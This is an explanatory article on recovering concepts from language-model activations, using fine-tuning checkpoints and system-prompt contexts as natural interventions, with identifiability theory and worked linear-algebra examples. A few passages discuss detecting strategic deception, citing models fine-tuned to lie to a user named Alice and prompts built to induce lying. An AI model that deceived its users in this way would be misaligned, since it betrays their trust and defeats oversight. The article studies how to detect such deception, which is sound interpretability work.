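# Fine-tuning runs and deployment contexts as natural interventions for identifying model concepts

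## Why can a model's concepts not simply be read off its activations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long vectors of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, often by looking for concepts in them, such as the sentiment of a passage or an intent to deceive. A related field, causal representation learning, studies when researchers can recover hidden causes from raw observations. Researchers might combine the two fields by using the changes a model goes through anyway, when its developers train it further or its users put it in a new setting, as experiments on its concepts.

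A model's concepts cannot be read directly off its activations, and collecting more activations of the same kind would not help. This is why we need interventions such as fine-tuning runs and changes in deployment context.

### Activations and concept directions

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token starts with its own vector, and each layer adds something to it. The residual stream is the running total after any layer, meaning the initial vector plus everything added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shared channel.

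What ends up in these vectors depends on latent factors, variables that nobody observes directly, such as sentiment or an intent to deceive. The function that turns latent factors into activations is the encoding. A latent factor is a concept, in the sense used here, if a person can name it and it makes a difference to the model's behaviour. (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly and allow for concepts that no human vocabulary covers.)

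Many researchers hypothesise that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. Under this hypothesis, if h is the activation vector for some text, φᵀh roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues find good support for the hypothesis for some concepts, and clear counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them.

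The usual way to find a concept direction is to train a probe. A researcher collects activations for texts with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and fits a simple linear classifier to predict the labels. High accuracy usually shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Sometimes the probe scores well only because it has memorised which words went with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check for this, which is to give word types random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

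In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. If the model becomes more polite as the vector gets longer, the vector can be used to control politeness, but it may also control several other things at once.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a small network that approximates each activation vector h as a combination Dz, where the columns of D form a large dictionary of candidate directions and z gives the weight of each. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero, so that only a few dictionary features are active at a time. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

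### The remixing argument

Training an ordinary autoencoder, without a sparsity term, does not uniquely determine its hidden coordinates. An encoder r turns an input x into hidden coordinates, a decoder q turns them back, and training minimises ‖x − q(r(x))‖². *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that replacing the pair (q, r) with (q∘a, a⁻¹∘r), for any invertible function a, leaves the reconstruction error unchanged for every input. The new encoder transforms the coordinates and the new decoder reverses the transformation before applying q, so the output is q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)).

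Suppose the inputs are sound recordings and an autoencoder's two hidden coordinates are the amount of speech, s, and the amount of music, m. A second autoencoder with coordinates u = s + m and v = s − m can reconstruct the recordings equally well, because its decoder can compute s = (u + v)/2 and m = (u − v)/2 and then apply the first decoder. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer the first autoencoder, even though increasing u alone in the second would increase both speech and music.

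The same freedom exists inside transformers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Causal Representation Learning*, Song (2026) states that if x = WA, then x = (WR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible R. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to compress language models. It relies on a theorem that one can rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks, adjust the weights to match, and leave the output unchanged. This works because the normalisation step between blocks divides a vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't alter. So the individual axes of the residual stream have no particular meaning. The same freedom doesn't extend to the hidden neurons inside a layer, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but Barez and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

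If the true factors are statistically independent, we can require the recovered coordinates to be independent too, as well as to reconstruct the activations. When the encoding is linear and the factors are not Gaussian (not bell-shaped), independent component analysis recovers them up to order and scale. It fails with Gaussian factors, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle.

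With a nonlinear encoding, independence alone cannot identify the original factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the argument to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given two observed quantities, x₁ and x₂, we can replace x₂ with its percentile among all cases that share the same x₁. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The same construction works when x₁ is any blend of the original factors, so finding two independent variables does not show that either is an original factor. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised the result, showing that there are always infinitely many solutions when the encoding is unrestricted.

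In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many remixings in which every new coordinate depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. The remixed factors generate exactly the same data as the originals, so a method that uses only the data cannot choose between them. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

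The theorems cover arbitrary encodings, but a language model's encoding may be much simpler, perhaps close to linear for many concepts. That would bring the problem nearer to the solvable case, though probably not all the way, since concepts in text tend to occur together and a model may well encode more of them than it has dimensions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that regaining identifiability requires extra structure.

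Sparsity is one candidate for that structure, and Song regards it as the constraint that lets a sparse autoencoder single out one coordinate system from its rotated versions. In practice it helps only partly. Barez and colleagues report that when the same sparse autoencoder is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that matching dictionaries would not be enough either, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct the data just as accurately while activating different features for some inputs. The paper also gives conditions under which the problem nearly disappears, including that features which occur together point in sufficiently distinct directions. These conditions guarantee that two training runs agree with each other,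 but not that the features they agree on are the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

### How exact an answer has to be

All these cases lack identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the unknown parameter is the chance of heads, enough tosses will determine it. But if a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Infinitely many pairs of μ and σ give the same chance, and more data cannot distinguish them.

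Theorists usually cannot find a unique answer, so they settle for one that is unique "up to" some ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues match the size of that ambiguity to what a researcher wants to do.

| Answer fixed up to | What stays open | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| A linear map and a shift | Each recovered coordinate may blend all the factors | Sorting texts into two classes |
| Blocks | Related factors may blend with one another, but not with those in other blocks | Steering |
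| Order and scale | Only which coordinate comes first, and its units | Editing individual pieces of knowledge |

The first row has the weakest requirement because a linear classifier still works when the concepts are linearly mixed. If some weighted sum of s and m separates two classes, some other weighted sum of u and v separates them equally well. Steering has to change one concept without changing unrelated ones, so it requires identifying at least the block that the concept belongs to. Editing a single item requires identifying that item on its own. Even the last row is a little optimistic for nonlinear problems, since each factor may be recovered only up to an unknown function of itself. Joshi and colleagues propose these as minimum requirements and leave open how well they hold up in experiments. But the ordering explains why an accurate probe for deception is such weak evidence that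 its direction represents only deception.

### Environments and interventions

Changes in conditions can also help identify latent factors. Suppose a café owner records how many hot and cold drinks the café sells each day. Both numbers depend on two latent factors, how many people walk past and how warm it is. More passers-by raise both numbers, while warmer weather raises cold drink sales and lowers hot drink sales. The owner can't identify these factors from the sales records alone, because "demand for hot drinks" and "demand for cold drinks" would explain the same numbers just as well. Then the council digs up the street for a month. Fewer people walk past, the weather follows its usual pattern, and both numbers drop. The drop shows how the number of passers-by affects sales when only that factor changes.

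The ordinary weeks and the month of roadworks are two environments, meaning settings for collecting data that differ in the distributions of some latent factors. The roadworks are an intervention because they changed the mechanism that sets one factor and left the other mechanisms alone. Crowds and weather still affected orders in the same way, which is an example of invariance. This intervention is natural because the council had its own reasons for digging and the owner treated the roadworks as an experiment only afterwards.

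This could have gone wrong if a heatwave had arrived in the same month, because both factors would have changed and the drop in sales would have combined their effects. If the owner had brought in a new menu, the link between the factors and sales would have changed, and the two periods would no longer have been comparable.

Joshi and colleagues argue that, in language models, nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without seeing cases where one changes and the other doesn't. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until somebody brings a magnet. The theory allows the change to come from various sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that recording which time period, country or patient each data point belongs to can make even a nonlinear encoding identifiable, provided that the factors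 vary enough across those periods, countries or patients.

### The shifts a model already undergoes

After a language model's initial training on a large body of text, developers fine-tune it, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference-based training, people or other models compare answers, and the developers adjust the model to favour the kind the judges preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward, for example when its code passes tests. These stages overlap in practice, and developers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, before and after each one.

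Deployment changes a model's input but not its weights. The company that runs a service writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Users bring their own requests and histories, and tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter add their results to the text the model processes. The same model may tutor a child in one conversation and sort a company's email in another.

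Labels for the concepts that matter most to safety are much harder to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice produces falsehoods, but perhaps only as a trained reflex. A prompt designed to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, in which case its false statement is sincere. A probe trained on either kind of example could be accurate and still have little to do with deception.

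The proposal is to use the shifts in place of the missing labels. A researcher would collect activations from many checkpoints and contexts, record which one each came from, and look for factors whose distribution changes between them while everything else stays the same. Developers already have that information, whereas labelling activations "deceptive" or "honest" requires a judgement that nobody quite knows how to make. Someone would still have to work out what each recovered factor means, but the data would have singled out that factor from infinitely many blends that would otherwise fit equally well.

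Parts of this approach already exist. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses environment labels to split a concept direction into a part shared across environments and a part specific to each, but it also needs concept labels. *Perturbation* (2026) uses fine-tuning as the intervention. The researchers train a model on a single corrupted example and trace which other examples are affected, on the theory that the effects will follow whatever abstractions the model uses. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning revealed suppressed features that were missing from a ranking of the most active features in the fine-tuned model alone.

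None of these proves that the shifts pick out the right factors. That depends first on whether a new system prompt or a round of fine-tuning counts as an environment, meaning that it changes a few factors without also changing how the model encodes them. It also depends on what we must assume about the factors, the encoding and the variety of the shifts for the comparison to have only one answer.

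## What do environments have to provide for hidden factors to be identified?

Researchers use data from several environments in two ways. Some look for a relation that stays the same in every environment, since a relation that holds while the rest of the system changes is a good candidate for a causal one. Others use the differences between environments to separate hidden factors. The proposal to find a model's concepts from its own training stages and contexts depends mainly on differences, but it also relies on invariance, because a difference is hard to interpret unless something else stayed the same.

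### Finding what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a target variable Y and a list of observed variables that might cause it. They assume that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. In the linear case,

Y = μ + Xγ + ε,

where the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, while the distribution of the candidate causes X can change in any way at all. The coefficients are nonzero only for the direct causes. A researcher goes through every subset of the candidates, tests whether one regression on that subset fits all the environments with the same noise, and keeps the subsets that pass. The identified causes are the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

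Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, was clearly more variable in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the researchers found no significant difference between the two datasets, so the subset containing that gene passed.

The researcher doesn't need to know what each environment changed, as long as no environment intervened on Y or on a hidden common cause. If all the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset of variables passes, including the empty one, so no variable appears in all of them. The researcher then learns nothing but makes no false claim. In a language model, if Y is whether an answer is deceptive, a fine-tuning run that changes how the model comes to deceive intervenes on Y, and the method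 no longer applies in its basic form.

Invariant causal prediction also requires the candidate variables to be chosen in advance, which is difficult when the data are pixels or activations. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to learn the variables as well. Their motivating example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, so it learns to look for green. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable. A learner given the two sets separately can use that instability as a reason to discard the link.

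The method learns a representation Φ of the raw input and a predictor w that acts on it. With Rᵉ as the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment separately.

That is difficult to optimise, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty, λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖², for each environment. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the prediction would not reduce the error in that environment.

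An example shows what the constraint rules out. Let X₁ have variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1, so that X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. If we predict Y from both variables, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. An ordinary regression therefore relies almost entirely on the effect, and its predictions are poor once something interferes with X₂. If we predict Y from X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would miss this predictor because the noise in Y changes between environments. The constraint of invariant risk minimization allows the noise to change, though later work found cases in which the penalty used in practice doesn't lead to the invariant predictor.

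Both methods need a labelled target, which limits their use for finding concepts such as deception, where researchers lack labels. Invariant risk minimization also doesn't determine the coordinates of the representation Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the classifier w can undo any invertible change to Φ, so the remixing argument applies here too. An invariant probe for deception might well generalise better than an ordinary one, but it wouldn't show which coordinates the model's factors occupy.

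### Separating two factors by what changes

Suppose that a model's activations have only two dimensions and encode two uncorrelated factors, sentiment along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1). A text with sentiment s and formality f has the activation vector (s + f, f). If both factors have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is

S₀ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

This matrix doesn't determine the directions. Two uncorrelated factors of variance ½, encoded along (2, 1) and (0, 1), would produce the same matrix, and so would infinitely many other pairs. Principal component analysis, a standard way to choose a pair, returns roughly (1, 0.62) and (−0.62, 1). Neither is a true direction, because the method always returns perpendicular directions and the true ones aren't perpendicular.

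Now suppose we collect activations in an environment where sentiment varies more, perhaps because the texts are reviews instead of manuals. The variance of sentiment rises to 4 and nothing else changes. The covariance matrix becomes

S₁ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]].

The inverse of S₀ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so

S₁S₀⁻¹ = [[4, −3], [0, 1]].

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. This matrix sends (1, 0) to (4, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so its eigenvectors are the directions for sentiment and formality. Its eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are the factors by which the two variances changed.

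If the columns of a matrix A are the true directions, then S₀ = AD₀Aᵀ and S₁ = AD₁Aᵀ, where D₀ and D₁ are diagonal matrices of the factors' variances. It follows that S₁S₀⁻¹ = A(D₁D₀⁻¹)A⁻¹, so the columns of A are eigenvectors of S₁S₀⁻¹. The rival directions (2, 1) and (0, 1) no longer fit. To produce the 5 in the top left corner of S₁, the factor along (2, 1) would need a variance of 1.25, but then the off-diagonal entries would be 2.5 instead of 1.

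If both variances rise to 4, S₁ is 4S₀, and S₁S₀⁻¹ is 4 times the identity matrix. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so we can't tell which ones are the factors, even though the activations changed a great deal. To identify the factors, we need the two variances to change by different ratios. With three factors, if two of the variances change by the same ratio, we can recover the direction of the third factor and the plane that contains the other two, but not their directions within that plane.

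The calculation also depends on the factors being uncorrelated in both environments. Suppose that reviews vary more in sentiment and also tend to be more formal when they are positive, so that the two factors have a covariance of 1. Then S₁ is [[7, 2], [2, 1]], and the eigenvectors of S₁S₀⁻¹ are about (4.3, 1) and (0.7, 1), which are both wrong. We couldn't tell this from the result, because two covariance matrices always yield some pair of directions. We could check the directions with a third environment, since comparing it with S₀ should produce the same ones.

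### Nonlinear encodings

With a nonlinear encoding, covariance matrices are no longer enough, and researchers have to make assumptions about whole distributions. One approach is nonlinear independent component analysis with an auxiliary variable u, which is something we observe alongside each data point and which shifts the distributions of the factors. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives the time at which a data point was recorded, and a second view of the same object, as examples. An environment label is another. As *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) sets out, the core condition is that the factors are independent of one another once we fix u. The log-density of the factors z₁, …, z_k is then a sum with a separate term for each,

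log p(z | u) = q₁(z₁, u) + … + q_k(z_k, u).

The factors can still be correlated in the pooled data, as long as they are unrelated within each environment. For example, sentiment and formality might both be higher in one environment than in another.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes a way to train a network under this condition. The researcher pairs every observation x with its true label u, creates a second dataset by shuffling the labels, and trains the network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The network's score must have the form ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + … + ψ_k(h_k(x), u), so it depends on x only through k numbers, each contributing a separate term. The true log-density also splits into a separate term for each factor. The numbers h₁(x), …, h_k(x) of a perfectly trained network therefore correspond to the factors, provided that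 the labels change the factors in enough different ways.

We can work out how many ways are enough from an argument that Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, lay out. Suppose that a rival set of coordinates also fits the data in every environment, and let τ be the function that turns the rival coordinates into the true factors. For each environment, take the difference between its log-density and that of a baseline environment. In both sets of coordinates this difference is a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate. If we differentiate it with respect to two different rival coordinates, j and l, every term that depends on only one of them disappears, which leaves

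Σᵢ dᵢ′ · ∂ⱼ∂ₗτᵢ + Σᵢ dᵢ″ · (∂ⱼτᵢ)(∂ₗτᵢ) = 0,

where dᵢ is the change in the log-density of factor i between the baseline and the environment, and the primes are derivatives.

The equation's 2k unknowns are k mixed derivatives of τ and k products of first derivatives. Each environment other than the baseline gives one such equation, so 2k + 1 environments give 2k equations. If their coefficients are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. When the product (∂ⱼτᵢ)(∂ₗτᵢ) is zero for every pair of different coordinates, factor i depends on only one rival coordinate. The rival coordinates are therefore the true factors in another order, each possibly transformed by its own function.

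### Factors that cause one another

Independence within every environment is a lot to expect of the concepts in a language model. An intent to deceive probably affects how confident an answer sounds, whatever the context. Interventional causal representation learning allows for this. It treats the factors as a causal system in which the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms,

p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ | the causes of zᵢ),

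and an intervention replaces one or more of the mechanisms. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes and gives it a new distribution. An imperfect one only changes how the factor responds to its causes.

Theorems that assume more about the system can require less of the interventions. According to Yi and colleagues, Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one perfect intervention on each factor is enough, and in the worst case necessary, when the causal relations and the encoding are both linear. That same year, Buchholz and colleagues allowed the encoding to be nonlinear but kept the relations among the factors linear and Gaussian. Their result doesn't require knowing which factor each intervention targeted. Theorems that assume no particular form for the encoding or the causal relations have usually required two sufficiently different perfect interventions on each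 factor. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, proved that one imperfect intervention on each factor can be enough if we know the interventions' targets in an order that puts causes before effects.

All these results concern interventions on one factor at a time, but a fine-tuning run is unlikely to change only one. For linear encodings, Yao and colleagues describe an extension by Varıcı and colleagues that covers interventions on several factors at once. It can be stated using a table with a row for each factor and a column for each environment, where an entry is 1 if the environment changed the factor and 0 otherwise. The factors are identifiable if the rows are linearly independent. For example, if one run changes both sentiment and formality and another changes only sentiment, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which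 are linearly independent. If every run changes both factors or neither, the rows are the same and the theorem gives no guarantee, however many such runs we add. This could easily happen with factors tied to goals and deception, since training that affects one may well affect the other.

### Does the shift have to be a causal intervention?

Yao and colleagues argue that many of these theorems depend less on causality than they appear to. They show that 30 existing results are special cases of a single principle: we can identify a group of factors by a property of the group that stays the same across datasets. The property might be the factors' exact values, as with two photographs of one object, or only their distribution, as with two environments.

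To apply the principle, we need to know which datasets share the property (the known grouping), and there must be at least two. We then look for an encoder with some coordinates that have the shared property in all of those datasets and keep all the information about the group of factors. Without the requirement to keep information, an encoder that always returned zero would qualify, since zero has the same distribution everywhere.

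Their paper's definition of an invariance also includes a separation condition, which requires that any coordinates that depend even partly on a factor outside the group break the invariance. In the example of sentiment and formality, the distribution of formality is the same in both environments. A weighted sum αs + βf has variance α² + β² in the original environment and 4α² + β² in the new one. These are equal only when α is zero, so every weighted sum that includes sentiment breaks the invariance. If the two environments were identical, no weighted sum would break it.

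Yao and colleagues give a case in which the condition fails. If all we know about a factor z₁ is that it is positive in both datasets, we can't distinguish it from the blend z₁ + z₂, which may also be positive in both. For an intervention on a single factor, they link the condition to a standard requirement called interventional discrepancy. The intervention must change the slope of the factor's log-density, given its causes, at almost every value of the factor. An intervention that altered only the most extreme values wouldn't meet this requirement.

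When both constraints and the separation condition hold, the theorem gives block-identifiability. The recovered coordinates contain all the information about the group of factors and none about anything else, although factors within the group may still be mixed together. This is enough for steering, according to Joshi and colleagues' matching of answers to uses. To separate the factors within a group, we need other environments that leave different groups unchanged. If one pair of environments leaves sentiment and formality unchanged, and another leaves formality and topic unchanged, formality is the only factor in both groups.

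The theorem identifies the factors that stayed the same, but the factor we care about may be one that changed. Yao and colleagues prove that the changed factors are not identifiable in general, because we can add any amount of an unchanged factor to them and still account for the data. They become identifiable as a block if they are independent of the unchanged factors and the encoder loses no information. We could recover the direction for sentiment as well as the one for formality because we assumed that the two were uncorrelated. Such independence is doubtful for deception, so it might be safer to find several environments that change other factors and leave deception unchanged.

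To test whether the shift has to be a real intervention, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three factors, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and changed it in a way that makes no causal sense. They gave z₂ a new distribution and cut its links to z₁ and z₃, while z₃ kept following the old values of z₂. They call this a "nintervention". They passed the factors through a nonlinear encoding and trained an autoencoder with a penalty on coordinates whose distribution changed. The learned coordinates predicted z₁ and z₃ well, with R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.86 and 0.87, but hardly predicted z₂ (R² of 0.07).

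This simulation had only three factors, but it agrees with the theorem. The result makes natural interventions easier to use, because we only have to show that a fine-tuning run or a system prompt left the distribution of some known set of factors unchanged and changed the rest enough. We don't have to show that it cleanly replaced a single mechanism.

Yao and colleagues also tested the principle on real videos of ants in groups of three, aiming to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. They treated different videos as environments and penalised differences in prediction error between them. In one version of the test, this cut the relative bias of the estimated effect from 100% to 20%. Raising the penalty further eventually made the results worse, because training then favoured invariance over accuracy. The experiment supports using invariance to improve estimates, but it can't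 confirm that the method found the true factors, because those are unknown.

Learning the causal graph, which shows which factors influence which, usually requires more than identifying the factors. Without assumptions about the form of the causal relations, we need real interventions. A pair of perfect interventions on each factor is enough to recover the graph. Imperfect interventions generally reveal only which factors are upstream of which, not which causes are direct. So someone who used natural shifts to find a factor for deception would not automatically know what causes it or what it causes in the model.

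### How many environments are enough?

The proofs for nonlinear independent component analysis fall outside the framework of Yao and colleagues, since they rely on the variety of the environments and not on anything the environments share. Yi and colleagues cover them with what they call concept modulation models. In these models, each environment sets a modulator, the modulator determines the distribution of the latent factors, and the factors produce the observation:

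environment → modulator → latent factors → observation.

The modulator might be how strongly a system prompt pushes the model towards formal language. The encoding and the rule that turns modulators into distributions are the same in all environments.

The central quantity is the log-density ratio between an environment a and a baseline a₀,

Δₐ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀).

Switching to rival coordinates multiplies the density at each point by a factor that depends on how much the new coordinates stretch the space there. This factor is the same in every environment, so it cancels out of the ratio. Two models that both fit the data must therefore have matching ratios, Δ′ₐ(z) = Δₐ(τ(z)), in every environment, where τ turns one model's coordinates into the other's. The fewer functions τ satisfy all these equations, the closer we are to identifying the factors. Because the encoding is shared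 and invertible, the ratio is also the same for the activations as for the factors. A researcher can estimate it, up to a constant, by training a classifier to distinguish one environment's activations from the baseline's.

The running example of Yi and colleagues is an exponential tilt,

p(z | a) ∝ q(z) exp(mₐ · z).

Here q is a distribution common to all environments, and the modulator mₐ is a vector that gives the direction and strength of the environment's push. If q is a standard normal distribution, the tilt simply moves its mean to mₐ. The log-density ratio is then

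Δₐ(z) = (mₐ − m₀) · z − constant,

so each environment apart from the baseline tells us the value of one weighted sum of the factors. Suppose that one context pushes sentiment and formality by (2, 1) relative to the baseline. The ratio gives us 2s + f for every text. If another context pushes them by (1, 1), we also get s + f, and the two sums together contain all the information about both factors. If the other context pushes them by (4, 2), we get 4s + 2f, which is the same information twice.

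To identify k factors, we need k linearly independent weighted sums, and so at least k + 1 environments including the baseline. Even then, we can identify the factors only up to a linear map and a shift, because we observe the sums but not the weights. Joshi and colleagues consider this enough for sorting texts into two classes, but not for steering. If we can assume that each context changes only one factor, each ratio equals that factor up to scale and a constant offset.

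The table below sets this result beside the earlier ones. The number of environments depends heavily on what else we are willing to assume.

| Assumptions | Environments for k factors | Factors recovered up to |
|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding; uncorrelated factors whose variances all change by different ratios | 2 | Order and scale |
| Exponential tilts in k linearly independent directions | k + 1 | A linear map and a shift |
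| Linear encoding and causal relations; a baseline and one perfect intervention on each factor | k + 1 | Order and scale |
| Two sufficiently different perfect interventions on each factor | At least 2k | Order and an unknown function of each factor |
| Factors independent within each environment, with enough variety between environments | 2k + 1 | Order and an unknown function of each factor |

A language model may well encode thousands of concepts, and nobody is likely to have thousands of suitably different fine-tuning runs. But fewer environments can still identify part of the factors. In the exponential-tilt example, Yi and colleagues show that the part lying in the space spanned by the observed differences, mₐ − m₀, is identifiable up to a linear map and a shift. The part outside that space can be arbitrary. With 1,000 factors and ten contexts, we could learn about at most nine dimensions.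 This might be enough if deception lay within those nine, but it could still be mixed with whatever else the contexts changed.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, 2025) reach a different kind of partial result by comparing classes of observations two at a time. Suppose pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Under their conditions, comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, and "shell" from the shark's. This comparison alone may not separate "predator" from "sleek body", which would take another class that has only one of them. Their conditions include independence of the concepts within each class and a preference for models with as few links as possible between classes and concepts. The guarantee is local, so it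 can hold for some concepts even when the classes don't vary enough to identify the rest.

Yi and colleagues also work out when the ratios can be extended to unobserved environments. If two interventions change different mechanisms and nothing else, the ratio for the combined intervention is the sum of their separate ratios. For a language model, if two system prompts act on separate mechanisms, activations collected under each prompt alone should predict the distribution of activations under both. A failed prediction would be evidence that the prompts interfere with each other or that the encoding has shifted.

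### The assumptions to test

Each method adds its own conditions on how the factors relate to one another. Yao and colleagues also leave out discrete factors, although many concepts in language seem closer to yes-or-no than to points on a scale, and they give no guarantees for limited amounts of data. The assumptions below recur in most methods that use changes to separate factors, and any of them could fail for a language model.

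1. The encoding is the same in every environment, so that differences in the activations come only from the factors. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and may change the encoding with them.

2. We know which environment each data point came from. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling datasets together, a common step in machine learning, destroys this information. For model checkpoints and system prompts, it's usually easy to keep. Yao and colleagues require something harder, which is to know which environments share an invariance. A label such as "checkpoint 3" doesn't tell us which factors the training left alone.

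3. The environments have sufficient variability. They must change the factors in enough different ways that no two factors, and no blends of factors, always change together. A large change can still be useless, as when both variances rose to 4.

4. The environments have overlapping support, meaning that any combination of factor values that can occur in one can also occur in the others. Otherwise the log-density ratio is infinite or undefined at some points. Yi and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover interventions that fix a factor at a single value. A system prompt that made a model refuse every request might come close to this.

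5. The encoding is invertible, so that different settings of the factors always produce different activations. If two settings produce the same activations, no analysis of those activations can tell them apart. This is a real worry for a model that encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, unless only a few of the concepts are active at a time.

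## Can prompts and deployment contexts serve as environments?

When only the prompt changes, the same function maps every text to activations. The encoding is therefore shared across contexts by construction, provided we count the context itself as a latent factor. This makes prompts and deployment contexts an easier case than fine-tuning.

A shared encoding guarantees less than we might hope, though, because most methods look for a single direction for each concept. Suppose that a model encodes sentiment s and formality f as three numbers,

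h = (s, f, 2sf),

where f is 1 in formal texts and −1 in informal ones. The function is invertible, since the first two numbers are the factors themselves. In formal texts h = (s, 1, 2s), so a change in sentiment moves the activations along (1, 0, 2). In informal texts h = (s, −1, −2s), and the same change moves them along (1, 0, −2). A probe fitted to formal texts would use the direction (1, 0, 2). On an informal text it would return s − 4s = −3s, so it would take positive texts for negative ones.

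If the encoding is linear, a given change in sentiment has the same effect on the activations of every text. Sparse shift autoencoders rely on that assumption and need no labels. A method called CARE lets a concept's direction vary between contexts, but it needs labelled examples.

### Learning from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts, though it isn't known which ones. For example, two product reviews might differ in sentiment and formality but not in language. The method doesn't require anyone to label the reviews or write pairs that differ in only one concept.

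Let c be the vector of concept values behind a text, and let z be the model's activation vector for the text's last token at the final layer. If the encoding is linear, z = Ac, where each column of A is a concept direction. Subtracting the activations of one text from those of the other gives

δz = z₂ − z₁ = A(c₂ − c₁) = Aδc.

Every concept that has the same value in both texts cancels out in the difference between their activations. This helps if the model encodes more concepts than its activations have dimensions, since the autoencoder only has to represent the concepts that vary within pairs.

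It takes the difference δz as its input. The encoder r and the decoder q are both affine, meaning that each one multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant:

r(δz) = W_e(δz − b_d) + b_e, and q(u) = W_d u + b_d.

Here u = r(δz) is the estimated list of concept changes. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that

minimise E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖², subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β,

where E is the average over pairs and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. The autoencoder may therefore use at most β concept changes per pair, on average, to explain the differences. Gradient-based training can't handle a count, so in practice the researchers limit the sum of the absolute values instead. After training, each column of W_d should be a steering vector for one concept.

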